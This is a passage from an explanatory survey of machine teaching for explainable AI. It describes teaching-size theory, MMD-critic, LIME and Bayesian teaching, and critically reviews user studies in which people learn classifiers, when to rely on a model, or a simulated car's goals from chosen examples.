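TS(c) = min<sub>S</sub> { δ(S) : the reader infers c from S },

where δ(S) is the length of the example set S in bits.

The reader in this work is a program that looks for the simplest rule. It tries the programs in a small language from shortest to longest and stops at the first one that reproduces every example. Because some programs run forever, it abandons each one after a time limit. Telle and colleagues prove that a teacher can convey to this reader every function that a program in the language can compute within that limit. Unlike Simon and Telle's reader, this one satisfies the Goldman–Mathias criterion for these functions.

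The experiments used a programming language with seven kinds of instruction for editing strings of 0s and 1s. Suppose the target program moves the first symbol of a string to the end, which takes 11 instructions. The example 0100 → 1000 is not enough, because a seven-instruction program that drops the first symbol and always adds a 0 to the end gives the same output. (A person might instead think the rule is to double a binary number.) Adding 10010 → 00101 rules out the shorter program. No single example is enough, because the reader can always find a short program that adds whichever symbol the example requires.

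Telle and colleagues ran the reader on 17,252 example sets of up to seven symbols and obtained 5,062 different programs. The shortest set had two or three examples for most of these programs and one example for only 663. When they restricted every set to one example, the reader found many long programs that had the required output written into them. Short contrasting examples can also take fewer symbols in total than one elaborate example. One program needed nine symbols with a single example but only four when the teacher could use two.

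The result Telle and colleagues emphasise most is that the example set almost always took fewer bits than the program it identified. The comparison somewhat favours the example sets, because the search excluded functions that needed a set longer than 15 bits but put no such cap on the programs. The saving is also limited. Ignoring time limits, a program could contain the example set and the reader's search procedure, and it would compute the same function. The shortest program can therefore be longer than the example set by at most the length of that procedure. *Conditional Teaching Size* (Garcia-Piqueras and Hernández-Orallo, 2021) explores this limit further.

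### Simplicity against fidelity

A longer example set can buy higher fidelity. Zhu and colleagues write the teacher's aim in a general form as minimising

teaching risk + η × teaching cost,

where the risk is how far the reader ends up from the target model, the cost is the burden of the examples, and η is the price of each unit of burden.

In this example, the bank's scores now have decimals and the cut-off is 61.83. The reader assumes the cut-off is halfway between the refused and the approved example. The risk is the percentage of scores from 0 to 100 that the reader gets wrong, and the cost is the number of significant digits. The last three columns give the total for three values of η.

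| Refused, approved | Digits | Wrong (%) | η = 0.01 | η = 0.1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 70 | 2 | 3.17 | 3.19 | 3.37 | **7.17** |
| 61, 62 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.37 | **0.73** | 8.33 |
| 61.82, 61.84 | 8 | 0 | **0.08** | 0.80 | 16.00 |

All three sets contain two examples, so teaching dimension cannot distinguish them. The best choice depends on η, which has to be estimated from evidence about how much effort an extra digit requires of the reader. Telle and colleagues suggest that this effort is why people don't teach with the number closest to the boundary, which would take unlimited precision to write down.

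The University of Bergen's *Machine Teaching for Explainable AI* project, which Telle manages, aims to find measures of simplicity that match what people find simple. The university's *Papers* includes a 2022 paper by Håvardstun, Ferri and colleagues on the trade-off between fidelity and teaching complexity. It also includes two papers on simplifying time series, *Optimal Robust Simplifications for Explaining Time Series Classifications* (2024) and *Evaluating Simplification Algorithms for Interpretability of Time Series Classification* (2025).

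Simplification changes the examples themselves. If a model classifies households by 24 hourly readings of electricity use, a teacher could replace the jagged curve of readings with three straight segments, which four points determine. The simplified curve is a new input, so the teacher has to run the target model on it. If the output stays the same, the reader has less to study and learns that the missing detail made no difference in this case. If the output changes, perhaps because the segments smoothed away a brief spike at 3 a.m., the simplified curve cannot replace the original, but showing both curves would still be useful because together they show that the detail matters. A simplification also has to be robust, because a curve whose class flips after a tiny further change could mislead the reader about the whole class.

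### Typical cases and exceptions

In *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) introduced MMD-critic, which assumes that the reader understands a collection by comparing new items with the examples shown. It first chooses typical cases (prototypes), then exceptions (criticisms).

The method needs a kernel, a function that measures how similar two items are. It compares the dataset X with the chosen set S by the squared maximum mean discrepancy:

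MMD² = (mean similarity within X) − 2 × (mean similarity between X and S) + (mean similarity within S)

The first term does not depend on S, so minimising the discrepancy means maximising twice the similarity between X and S, minus the similarity within S. This favours prototypes that resemble the data but not one another.

For example, suppose ten photographs of dogs show six standing, three lying down and one in a costume. The similarity is 1 for two photographs of the same kind and 0 otherwise. A single standing dog scores 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. Adding a dog lying down raises the score to 0.4, while adding a second standing dog, or the one in costume, leaves it at 0.2. The best set of three prototypes is two standing dogs and one lying down, which scores 0.44.

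To find criticisms, the method computes each item's mean similarity to the data minus its mean similarity to the prototypes. This difference is about −0.07 for a standing dog, −0.03 for one lying down and 0.1 for the dog in costume. The dog in costume is furthest from zero, so it becomes the criticism. If the method selects several criticisms, another term in the objective keeps them different from each other.

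In a collection of photographs of two dog breeds, the criticisms included dogs in costumes, dogs in motion and a black-and-white picture. Someone who saw only the three prototypes would not know that the collection contained dogs in costumes. Typical cases can also share a feature by accident, such as a colour or a pose, and the reader may mistake it for a defining one.

The method searches greedily, adding one item at a time. This search reaches at least 63% of the best possible score if the objective is monotone, meaning that extra items never lower the score, and submodular, meaning that an item adds less the more the set already contains. Jitkrittum (2017), in a talk with the same title, gives conditions on the kernel that guarantee both properties, but they are severe. For 1,000 items, the similarity between any two different items must be no more than about a billionth of an item's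 similarity to itself. The conditions therefore give no guarantee for ordinary measures of similarity. They are sufficient but not necessary, however, and the greedy search does find the best set for the ten dogs.

The computational test used handwritten digits. A program gave each new digit the label of its nearest prototype, and its error rate was similar to or lower than when two older methods chose the prototypes. The error rate fell especially fast as the first few prototypes were added. The test did not use the criticisms.

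Kim and colleagues tried the criticisms in a pilot with four people. Each question showed six groups of animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and asked which group a new picture belonged to. Average accuracy was 87.5% with prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes alone, 55% with randomly chosen pictures and 56% with all the pictures. People answered fastest with prototypes alone, taking 1.04 minutes per question, compared with 1.37 when criticisms were added. With so few participants and standard deviations between 20 and 41 percentage points, the advantage of adding criticisms could easily be due to chance. In NIPS's published reviews (2016), one reviewer objected that people might have done as well with criticisms chosen at random, and another noted that the paper had no comparison with existing ways of finding outliers.

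The method summarises data, so the pilot did not involve a target model. For the method to describe a model, each selected item has to be labelled with the model's output, and the choice of items has to depend on those outputs. One way is to run the method separately on the inputs the model accepts and the inputs it refuses. If the reader predicts that an input will get the same output as the nearest prototype, the most useful criticisms would be the inputs for which that prediction differs from the model's output. At the bank, these would lie between the cut-off and the point halfway between the nearest accepted and refused prototypes.

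### Cases that cover the important features

Examples can also carry notes about which parts of the input mattered. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, produces such notes for any classifier in four steps:

1. It makes many altered copies of one input, for instance by deleting words at random.
2. It runs the target model on each copy.
3. It weights the copies by how close they are to the original.
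4. It fits a simple linear model, limited to a few words, that imitates the target model's outputs on the weighted copies.

The weights of that linear model are the explanation. LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π<sub>x</sub>) + Ω(g). L measures how badly g imitates the target model f near the input x, π<sub>x</sub> defines what counts as near, and Ω measures the complexity of g. This again trades fidelity against simplicity, but for one neighbourhood at a time.

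Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The explanation for one post gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that nobody would notice this from the raw data or the predictions alone. That is a fair criticism of a set of unedited posts, but a pair of examples that differed only in the word "Posting" could also have revealed the classifier's reliance on it. LIME's weights summarize the classifier's outputs on many such edited copies.

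Explaining one case shows only a small part of what a model does, and a reader has time for only a limited number of cases. Submodular pick, or SP-LIME, chooses cases whose explanations together cover the important features. A feature's importance depends on how much it matters across all the explanations, and each feature counts only once, even if it appears in several of the chosen cases.

Suppose there are five posts, with these words in their explanations:

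- post 1: "Posting" and "Host";
- post 2: "Posting" and "Re";
- post 3: "Posting" and "Host";
- post 4: "God";
- post 5: "Host" and "Re".

If a word's importance is the number of explanations that contain it, "Posting" and "Host" are worth 3 points each, "Re" is worth 2 and "God" is worth 1. Posts 1 and 3 have the highest individual totals, at 6 each, but together they cover only 6 of the 9 points because their explanations contain the same words. A greedy search picks post 1 and then post 2, which adds "Re" and brings the total to 8. Repeated words add nothing, so this objective is submodular. Adding a post also never lowers the total, so the 63% guarantee applies without any condition on similarity.

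Submodular pick favours features that matter often, so it tends to pass over those that matter in only a few cases. In the example, the reader doesn't see "God", the only word related to religion. The method also gives no importance to a hidden trigger that occurs in none of the available inputs.

The method assumes that the reader understands the features and can apply a feature's weight from one case to another. The second assumption is risky because, as Ribeiro and colleagues stress, an explanation can be accurate near one input and wrong elsewhere. If a model treats "bad" as negative but "not bad" as positive, a reader who has learned the weight of "bad" from one review will mispredict the model's output on a review that says "not bad". The features can also be unsuitable. LIME explains images by showing or hiding patches, which cannot convey that a model calls a picture "retro" because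 all of it is sepia.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME with simulated users and with people, on tasks about trust. For example, non-experts could choose which of two classifiers would generalise better. This skill is useful, but it differs from predicting a classifier's outputs. Someone who sees that the explanation gives weight to the word "Posting" can reject the classifier and still have little idea how it would label the next post.

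### When the assumed reader is wrong

Examples chosen for one kind of reader can fail for another. In Zhu and colleagues' ridge-regression example, the point (1, 2) conveys a slope of 1 only if the reader's pull towards zero has strength 1, as the teacher believes. If the strength is really 2, the reader infers a slope of 2/3. A reader who knew about the teacher's mistake could correct for it by treating the point as (1, 3), but one who didn't would have no reason to suspect an error. The point (10, 10) is much less sensitive to the same mistake, which lowers the slope only from 0.99 to 0.98.

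The teacher at the bank might have the reader's prior backwards, with the reader actually giving the band 0.5 and the cut-off of 50 only 0.1. The teacher would still favour (55, refuse), but that example would now leave the reader with a belief of 0.44 in the true rule and 0.56 in the band. A reader who acts on the more probable rule would then expect refusals for every score from 91 to 100, even though the example was true and the reader reasoned correctly from it.

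Testing the examples on a simulated reader cannot show that real readers differ from the one the teacher assumed if the simulation uses that same assumed reader. In Telle and colleagues' experiments, the simulated reader recovers the right program from every set in the final list because they built the list by running that reader. A person with different ideas about which rules are simple might recover few of the programs.

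The teacher can reduce the risk by testing the reader. In the regression example, the teacher could show (1, 1) and ask for a prediction at 1. An answer of 1/2 means the strength of the pull is 1, and an answer of 1/3 means it is 2. If the answers are noisy, the teacher has to ask several times. Zhu and colleagues also consider a teacher who must use one set of examples for many readers. This teacher can aim for the best average result or try to make the worst reader's result as good as possible.

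Either example alone leaves one of the two readers at the bank with a belief of 0.44 in the true rule, while both examples together bring both readers to 1. A teacher who doesn't know the reader's prior therefore needs one extra example here. The number of extra examples can be much larger, as it was for the reader who looked for a cut-off on a single unknown feature.

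## Experiments in which people learn a classifier from examples

A set of examples that teaches a simulated reader may still confuse a person, so experimenters also need to test whether people can predict the model's outputs after seeing the examples. Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluating XAI* that most user studies of explanations instead measure satisfaction, trust and other opinions, which may not match what people have learned.

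### People expect the classifier to agree with them

In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues asked 631 people to predict the decisions of ResNet-50, a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Each question showed a photograph and two categories, and the participant had to say which one the network had chosen. Each person answered about 150 questions and never learned which answers were right. The researchers picked the photographs so that the network misclassified two thirds of them.

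The 76 participants who saw only the photograph and the category names had a fidelity of 49.8%, about the same as tossing a coin. But they weren't guessing at random, because they predicted the network's answer 85% of the time when it was right and only 33% of the time when it was wrong. Someone who knew every correct label, and expected the network to know them too, would score 100% and 0%. The researchers call this *belief projection*, meaning that people use their own judgement as their prediction of the model's. The effect was stronger when the two categories were familiar enough to tell apart easily. Participants were then better at predicting the network's correct answers and worse at predicting its errors.

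Another 66 participants also saw four example photographs, two from each category, and saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influence the network's answer. Bayesian teaching selected both the examples and the pixels. Fidelity in this group was 55.0%, and the difference from the first group was far too large to be due to chance.

The overall effect of the explanations depends on how many of the photographs the network gets wrong. With the explanations, participants did better on the network's errors (44.0% against 32.5%) but worse on its correct answers (78.9% against 85.3%). At those rates, the explanations raise fidelity only if the network is wrong about more than roughly 36% of the photographs. If the network were right about three-quarters of them, fidelity would fall from about 72% to 70%.

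Part of the gain on errors could also have come from general doubt about the network's accuracy. Suppose participants had learned nothing about the network but had randomly switched to the other label in about 7% of the cases where they would have chosen the correct one. Their score on the network's correct answers would have dropped as much as it did, and their score on its errors would have risen to about 38%. It actually rose to 44%, so participants did learn something from the explanations about which photographs the network gets wrong.

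For each photograph, the researchers used the network's answer to choose new examples and compute new maps. Participants therefore had new help with every question, and that help depended on the answer they were trying to predict. The experiment did not test the harder task of studying one set of examples and then predicting the model's outputs without help.

### Whole examples and saliency maps

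With 15 conditions, the experiment could separate the effects of examples and maps. The maps helped people find errors. In one question, the network had classified a photograph of a barn as a flagpole. The map gives more weight to the weathervane than to the building, and a participant who notices this may suspect a mistake. Across all conditions, maps increased the odds of a correct prediction by about half when the network was wrong, but cut them by about 40% when it was right, because people also doubted correct answers.

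Adding whole examples made no significant difference, whether the network was right (p = 0.11) or wrong (p = 0.49). But when the network was right, examples selected by Bayesian teaching roughly doubled the odds of a correct prediction compared with random ones. Since examples as a whole had no significant effect, the random ones may have made predictions less accurate. When the network was wrong, the selected examples had no clear advantage over random ones (p = 0.08).

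The benefit was greatest for unfamiliar categories. Someone who can't tell a Norwich terrier from a Border terrier can learn the difference from two photographs of each, then identify the correct breed and expect the network to do the same, perhaps without learning much about the network.

These results also test the assumed reader, a version of ResNet-50 with a different final layer. Its estimate of how helpful the examples were predicted how well people did when the network was right, but not when the network was wrong (p = 0.89). So the method could not identify the examples that would reveal a mistake.

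Participants also differed more from one another with the explanations than without them. This form of Bayesian teaching assumes the same reader for everyone. *I-CEE* (2023) criticises it for ignoring differences in expertise and proposes fitting the explanations to a model of each user.

In a follow-up study, people preferred the selected examples to random ones by a small margin, and to deliberately misleading ones by a large margin. This is some evidence that the selection makes sense to people, but it doesn't show that they can predict what the network will do.

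### Examples from a network trained to teach

Neural networks can also learn to choose examples, but a teacher and a student trained together may settle on a code that people can't interpret, like the two dots that stood for a rectangle in OpenAI's work. Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017), in *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples*, avoided this by training the two separately. They first trained the student on random examples of each concept. If the concept is a rectangle and the examples are points inside it, the student learns to guess rectangles that contain all the points it receives. They then kept the student fixed and trained the teacher to choose examples for it. Since this student treats every example as a point inside the rectangle, the most informative pair lies at opposite corners, and the teacher learns to give points close to those. People who play the teacher tend to do the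 same.

The two-step method also worked for concepts defined by properties, such as "red" or "red circle". The best strategy is to show two images that share only the required properties. The teacher did this 87% of the time, compared with 36% for random examples and 0% for a jointly trained teacher. To teach a category of animal, it always picked two pictures whose closest shared category was the right one, such as an orangutan and a siamang for "ape". A jointly trained teacher did this at most 20% of the time. Training the student first and then training both jointly didn't help, so the student has to stay fixed while the teacher learns.

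These percentages measure how closely the teacher's choices match strategies that the researchers found intuitive. The researchers also tested the two-step teacher's examples on people, but not the jointly trained teacher's. People would very plausibly learn little from the latter, but the experiments don't show this directly.

In one test, 80 people saw two examples of each of ten concepts and, for each concept, decided which of four new images belonged to it. Two of the four always did, so guessing would give 50%. People who saw the teacher's examples were right 76% of the time, and those who saw random examples were right 71% of the time. The gain is statistically significant but small, given how much better the teacher's examples were in theory.

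The other test was much harder. Sixty people had to learn concepts that consisted of lines of roughly two lengths, again from two examples each. An answer counted as correct only if the person rated all five test lines correctly. Average accuracy was 18% with the teacher's examples and 8% with random ones.

Many participants seem to have assumed that if a short line and a long line belonged to the concept, a medium one did too. The ten concepts used every pair of the lengths 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20, and the five test lines had those same lengths. In six concepts, at least one test line fell between the two correct lengths, so a participant who made this assumption could get at most four concepts right, even with perfect examples of both lengths. In the test with images, people gave too much weight to colour. The student network had learned from its training what kinds of concept to expect, but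 nobody had told the participants what to expect.

### Telling people which features matter

One remedy for a mismatch like this is to tell people what kind of rule to look for. Researchers at the University of Bergen studied this with a target model that had learned a logical rule about letters. *Machine Teaching for Explainable AI: Proof of Concept* (2022), a master's thesis from the university, describes the basic system. A convolutional network classifies small pictures containing letters, and a program selects examples to explain the network's behaviour to a person.

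In later experiments with people, the letters could also vary in size and angle. The program assumed that readers look for a short logical formula that fits the examples, and it treated pictures with fewer letters as simpler. Some tests examined the effect of knowing which features are essential. This knowledge should help, because a reader who knows which two of four letters matter needs at most four examples instead of 16.

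The participants identified the rules more successfully from the selected examples than from random ones. Pairwise tests of the average results of three groups gave p-values of 0.0297, 0.0013 and 0.0747. The first two differences are significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, but only the second remains significant after a strict correction for running three tests, which lowers the threshold to about 0.017.

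These rules came from a trained network, unlike the concepts in Milli and colleagues' tests. The network was still unusually easy to explain, because the researchers had trained it on a rule they already knew and could state in a short formula.

### What makes an example easy to learn from

The Bergen program favors pictures with few letters on the assumption that people learn better from simple examples. Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples* by asking 151 people to teach sets of three short bead patterns, or motifs. Participants taught each set by making a single necklace of ten green and orange beads that contained all three motifs.

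Suppose the colours are written as 0 and 1, and the motifs are 000, 11 and 001. The necklaces 0000000111 and 0001100011 both contain all three. The first also fits 13 wrong sets of motifs and the second fits 46, so a program based on Bayesian teaching favours the first. The first is also simpler, in the sense that a shorter computer program could generate it, although nobody had instructed the teaching program to prefer simple necklaces.

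The human teachers made necklaces that were simpler still. For the motifs 00, 100 and 101, people tended to make 0010010100, in which the three motifs appear one after another from the left. The program gave a higher probability to 1000000101. Adding a penalty for complexity to the program didn't fully close the gap. The program matched people's choices best when the researchers made it favor motifs in left-to-right order.

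In a second experiment, 295 people tried to work out the motifs from single necklaces. Each person saw six necklaces made by human teachers, six chosen by the program and six picked at random from those that contained the right motifs, without knowing which were which. They named the most motifs correctly when a person had made the necklace and the fewest when it had been picked at random. Overall, people did better with simpler necklaces.

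The participants also had to make two new necklaces containing the motifs. On this task, the human teachers' examples were better than random ones, but the program's had no clear advantage (p = 0.276). This may be partly because the task left little room for improvement, since the new necklaces were on average about half a bead away from a correct one.

One necklace doesn't contain enough information to determine the answer, so even with these carefully chosen examples, people identified only about one motif in three. A simulated learner that assumed the examples were chosen at random did slightly better, at 1.17 motifs compared with 0.99 for people.

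The experiment did not use a trained model, but it is relevant to explaining one. A program can correctly calculate which example leaves the fewest alternatives and still choose a worse example than an ordinary person would, because people share habits, such as reading from left to right, that the program does not take into account.

### Counterfactuals and free experiments

People might also learn more by testing the model themselves. In theory, a teacher who can interact with the learner needs far fewer examples, and people might benefit similarly from trying inputs to check their guesses.

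Håvardstun, Ferri and colleagues (2024), in *XAI for Time Series Classification*, tested this with 65 volunteers, all informatics students or researchers. The target models classified 24-hour curves. They labelled household electricity use as winter or summer, and both pedestrian counts on a street corner and power use at a car-charging station as weekday or weekend. The two classes appeared on screen as blue and pink.

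One group saw three typical curves from each class. A second group saw the same six curves, each with a counterfactual, a modified version of the curve that the model put in the other class. The third group could also drag individual points of a curve up or down and watch the model's classification and confidence change. Everyone then predicted the model's output for ten real curves from each dataset they worked on, without access to the examples.

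| Shown in training | Household power | Pedestrians | Car charging | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical curves | 65.9% | 79.4% | 65.3% | 70.2% |
| Typical curves and counterfactuals | 61.9% | 81.3% | 54.4% | 65.9% |
| The same, plus free experiments | 60.2% | 76.2% | 55.7% | 64.0% |

The group with the least information did best overall, so there is no sign that counterfactuals or free experiments helped. Håvardstun and colleagues report no significance test, and a gap of six points could easily be chance with about 20 people in each group and a wide spread of scores.

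They suggest several explanations. Non-experts may be unable to use the extra information. Or a rough rule that works for, say, 80% of curves may seem wrong to someone who has found exceptions, and that person may then replace it with a worse one. The third group also spent no more time than the others, about 16 minutes across all three datasets, although experimenting properly ought to take longer.

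The results varied much more between datasets than between groups. Everyone did best on the pedestrian counts, where some participants could state the rule that a sharp dip at the start of the curve means blue. People can learn a rule like that from a few typical curves, without counterfactuals.

The study had no group without examples, and 50% is a misleading baseline. In the household data, 259 of the 363 curves belong to one class, and the model classified 98% of curves correctly. If the test curves were a random sample, anyone who always gave the more common answer would have matched the model about 70% of the time. The participants matched it 62.7% of the time on average. They saw three typical curves of each class, so they couldn't have known which answer was more common, but their score doesn't show that they had learned much about the model.

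An earlier experiment with counterfactuals also gave uncertain results. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2019), graduate students in machine learning learned to distinguish two kinds of bird from nine training pictures and then classified five more without help. Students who had seen counterfactual explanations did better than those who had seen none, but only at a confidence level of 87%, below the customary 95%. For the comparison with students who had seen saliency maps, the confidence level was 51%, which is no evidence of a difference. In an additional study, nine people with no knowledge of machine learning averaged 72.4% with the counterfactuals and 61.7% without. Since the test was about identifying birds, even a clear improvement wouldn't have shown that people could predict the classifier's mistakes.

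### Examples against rules

Telling people a rule may be easier than having them infer it from examples. Van der Waa and colleagues compared the two approaches using a fictional system that advises people with diabetes to take more or less insulin than usual. Six factors could affect the advice. For instance, the system recommended a higher dose if the temperature was above 26 °C and a lower one if the person planned more than 17 minutes of exercise. Three other factors, such as mood, had no effect.

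The experiment had 45 participants, none of whom had diabetes, in three groups of 15. Everyone saw 18 situations with the system's advice. One group also saw a rule for each situation, which stated the deciding factor and the values at which the advice would change. Another group saw the most similar past case in which the same advice had proved correct and the most similar one in which the opposite advice had. The third group saw no explanation. All participants then predicted the system's advice in 30 new situations and named the factor they thought was decisive.

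People who saw rules, examples or no explanation did not differ significantly in how well they predicted the advice (p = 0.264). Rules helped people name the decisive factor more than either other condition did (p < 0.001), while examples did not help significantly more than no explanation (p = 0.796). People who saw rules also rated their own understanding higher than people who saw no explanation, but they did not predict the advice significantly better, so a questionnaire alone would have given too favourable an impression of the rules.

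This is weaker evidence against examples than it may seem, because the group without explanations also saw 18 inputs with the system's outputs, which are themselves examples. The experiment therefore tested whether a pair of contrasting cases adds anything to examples people already have. With only 15 people in each group, it could have detected only a large difference in prediction.

The comparison also gave rules an advantage they often lack in practice. The fictional system followed a few simple thresholds, and the researchers wrote the explanations by hand, so every rule was accurate and short. Any short rule for ResNet-50 would be an approximation, and people would have to learn where it fails.

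In a second experiment, with 45 different people, both rules and examples seemed to make participants more willing to follow the system's advice even when it was wrong, and neither improved their decisions.

### Small rule spaces and familiar inputs

Most of the rules in these experiments came from a short list. The necklace task has 220 possible sets of three motifs, and Milli and colleagues' test with images has 107 concepts, if each concept fixes one, two or three of the four properties. A participant who understood the task could in principle consider every candidate. Abriola, Tano and colleagues (2021) note in *A logical framework to study concept-learning biases* that an incomplete set of examples usually fits an exponentially large number of rules, and that people prefer some of these to others. With a real classifier, a reader has to rely far more on such preferences, and success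 with 220 candidates is weak evidence that they will lead the reader to the right function.

The test inputs also resembled the examples. Håvardstun and colleagues remark that a model is harder to explain than a dataset because it classifies any input, including artificial ones, but their tests used only real curves. Someone could do well on these without knowing how the model classifies a day on which a household uses no electricity until noon.

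On ordinary inputs, people can also predict a model's answers by knowing the subject, without having learned anything about the model. A person who could always tell winter from summer would have scored 98% fidelity on the household curves without seeing any examples of the model's behaviour. Yang, Vong and colleagues guard against this by reporting results separately for the network's correct answers and its errors.

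## Experiments in which people learn an AI's errors or goals from examples

For people who already know a subject well, the most useful examples show where the model goes wrong. They may not need to know what it would output in each case. A doctor using a diagnostic model, for instance, mainly needs to know when to rely on it. Examples can also show people the goal of a system that acts over time, such as a self-driving car. Someone who knows the goal can work out much of the system's behaviour.

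### When to rely on the model

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2022), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, choose examples that teach people when to let a model answer for them. They assume a reader who starts with some habit, such as relying on the model whenever a question looks hard, and who changes it only for cases that resemble an example. Each example carries a lesson, either "rely on the model" or "answer yourself". The reader applies the lesson of example z<sub>i</sub> to a new case z if

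K(z, z<sub>i</sub>) > γ<sub>i</sub>,

where K measures similarity and the threshold γ<sub>i</sub> sets the size of the region around the example. If several examples qualify, the reader takes a vote weighted by similarity. If none does, the old habit decides.

Suppose both thresholds are 0.5. A question about tulips has a similarity of 0.8 to an example about orchids, which the model got wrong, and 0.6 to an example about garden design, which the model got right. The reader answers the tulip question without the model. A question about football resembles neither example, so the reader treats it as before.

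At each step, the selection method adds the example and region that would most reduce the errors the person and the model make as a team. In the strictest version, the same decision must be best for every known case in a region, and the 63% guarantee for greedy search then applies to the reduction in errors. Mozannar and colleagues state that the guarantee assumes people don't apply a lesson to cases where it fails. Nobody can observe how widely a person applies a lesson, so the teaching procedure tries to influence this by showing one case near the inner edge of the region and a contrasting one at its boundary, then asking the person to write down a rule.

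The main trial used questions that require facts from two Wikipedia passages. The researchers first examined a leading question-answering model, but found only a few small regions where it failed. They therefore simulated an AI that was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others. They divided 150 people into three equal groups:

- The first group answered nine selected questions with feedback, saw the contrasting cases and ten words typical of each region, and wrote a rule for each question.
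- The second group answered nine questions selected with LIME, also with feedback and written rules, and looked at nine more.
- The third group had no teaching but could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it, which the other two groups could not.

Everyone was then given 15 new questions, seven of which the AI could answer. The scores below, out of 100, measure word overlap with the correct answer.

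| Group | All questions | Questions left to the AI | Questions people answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected examples | 58.2 | 50.7 | 67.6 |
| LIME examples | 52.9 | 48.1 | 56.9 |
| No teaching | 57.6 | 57.8 | 57.6 |

In the first group, 25 of 50 people wrote accurate rules, such as that the AI is bad at questions about flowers, compared with 14 of 50 in the LIME group (p = 0.02). However, the LIME group didn't see the contrasting cases or the typical words. For the region about flowers, the typical words included "genus", "species" and "flowering", which come close to stating the rule, so the choice of examples may explain only part of the difference.

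The people with accurate rules scored 62.8 overall, compared with 53.5 for the rest of their group. They may have been more careful readers to begin with, so the rules may not have caused the difference.

On questions left to the AI, the first group scored 50.7, with a margin of error of 4.7. That is not clearly better than the score of about 47 expected from leaving questions to the AI at random, since it was right on seven of 15. Even the people with accurate rules scored only 53.4, although following the rules perfectly would have brought them close to 100. Mozannar and colleagues observe that people often ignored their own rules. On the questions they answered themselves, however, the first group scored significantly higher than either of the other groups.

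The trial may understate what the method can do, because the teacher knew nothing about the participants' habits or weaknesses. In simulations with 30 examples, a teacher with full information brought the reader to within 6.4 percentage points of the best possible accuracy. The gap was 6.9 points when the teacher didn't know the reader's habit, and 13.5 when it didn't know which questions the reader tends to get wrong, not far below the 16.7 points for a reader with no teaching.

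### Fitting the examples to the person

*I-CEE* tries to supply that missing knowledge for image classifiers. The user first labels some images. The method uses these labels to estimate how much the user relies on each visual concept behind the classifier's decisions, such as colour or shape, and to build a simulated user. It then selects the images for which an explanation would most reduce the simulated user's confidence in the classifier's label. The idea comes from education research, which has found that people learn more from errors they were confident about.

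In a simulation, one user could distinguish objects only by colour and another only by shape. Examples selected for the shape user did little to help the colour user predict the classifier.

In the trial with 100 people, the researchers gave everyone the same gap in knowledge instead of estimating each person's expertise. They had participants first study images from four categories as if there were only two, and used examples selected in advance for a simulated user with that gap. Participants saw 20 images with explanations and predicted the classifier's labels for 15 more. For road signs, accuracy was 11.5% higher than with Bayesian teaching (p = 0.007). For birds, there was no significant difference overall. On the six bird images that the classifier got wrong, the scores were 46.3% and 40.3%, with no significance test reported. So examples can help fill a gap that the teacher knows about,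 at least for road signs, but the trial did not test whether a program can find a real user's gaps.

### What a car's driving reveals about its goals

A system that acts over time follows a policy, a rule for choosing an action in every situation. Many policies come from maximising a reward function, which scores outcomes. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (2017), Huang, Held and colleagues used a simulated car whose reward function gave weights θ to five features, including its distance from other cars and how sharply it accelerated. They assumed that the viewer knew the features but not the weights.

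After watching the car take the paths ξ<sub>1</sub> to ξ<sub>n</sub> in n situations, the viewer's belief in a set of weights is

P(θ | ξ<sub>1</sub>, …, ξ<sub>n</sub>) ∝ P(θ) × P(ξ<sub>1</sub> | θ) × … × P(ξ<sub>n</sub> | θ).

This is Bayesian updating, and the program greedily selects the situations that most increase belief in the true weights. The difficult part is P(ξ | θ), how plausible the viewer finds a path if the car has the weights θ. An exact viewer rejects any weights for which the observed path is not the best one. A tolerant viewer rejects weights only if their best path differs from the observed one by more than a distance τ. A gradual viewer multiplies the probability of the weights by e<sup>−λd</sup>, where d is the distance between their best path and the observed one, so it never rejects any weights completely.

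Suppose a car merges just ahead of another, and three driving styles are equally plausible beforehand. The average distance between the observed path and each style's best path is 0 metres for a bold car (the true style), 2 for a moderate one and 20 for a timid one. With τ = 5 and λ = 0.1, the viewers end up with these beliefs:

| Driving style | Exact | Tolerant | Gradual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold (true) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
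| Moderate | 0 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Timid | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |

The exact viewer needs no further examples. The other two would benefit from seeing a situation in which bold and moderate cars visibly behave differently. None of the viewers would learn anything from an empty road, because all three cars would drive the same way on it.

The program could choose from 21,216 highway situations, and a single one was enough for the exact viewer. In a study of 191 people, 161 of whom passed an attention check, participants watched the selected examples and then judged which of four paths the car would take in each of six new situations. Their scores also reflected how confident they were. Participants scored higher with examples selected for the tolerant viewer than with the single example selected for the exact viewer (p = 0.025). Most of the other approximate models had no clear advantage over the exact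 one, and even the best was not significantly better than eight randomly chosen situations (p = 0.23).

This seems to be because people generalised from the manoeuvres they saw. Those who had seen the car merge in front of another, but never behind, tended to expect it always to merge in front. When it merged behind instead, they did worse than people who had seen no merging. After the researchers added examples to cover every manoeuvre, the selected set beat random situations (p = 0.049), while random situations with the same coverage did not (p = 0.159). This evidence is fragile because the researchers chose the tolerant model for its performance, added coverage in response to the first results, and did not correct for the number of comparisons. The number of examples had almost no correlation with people's scores (r = 0.03).

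### Situations where the choice of action matters

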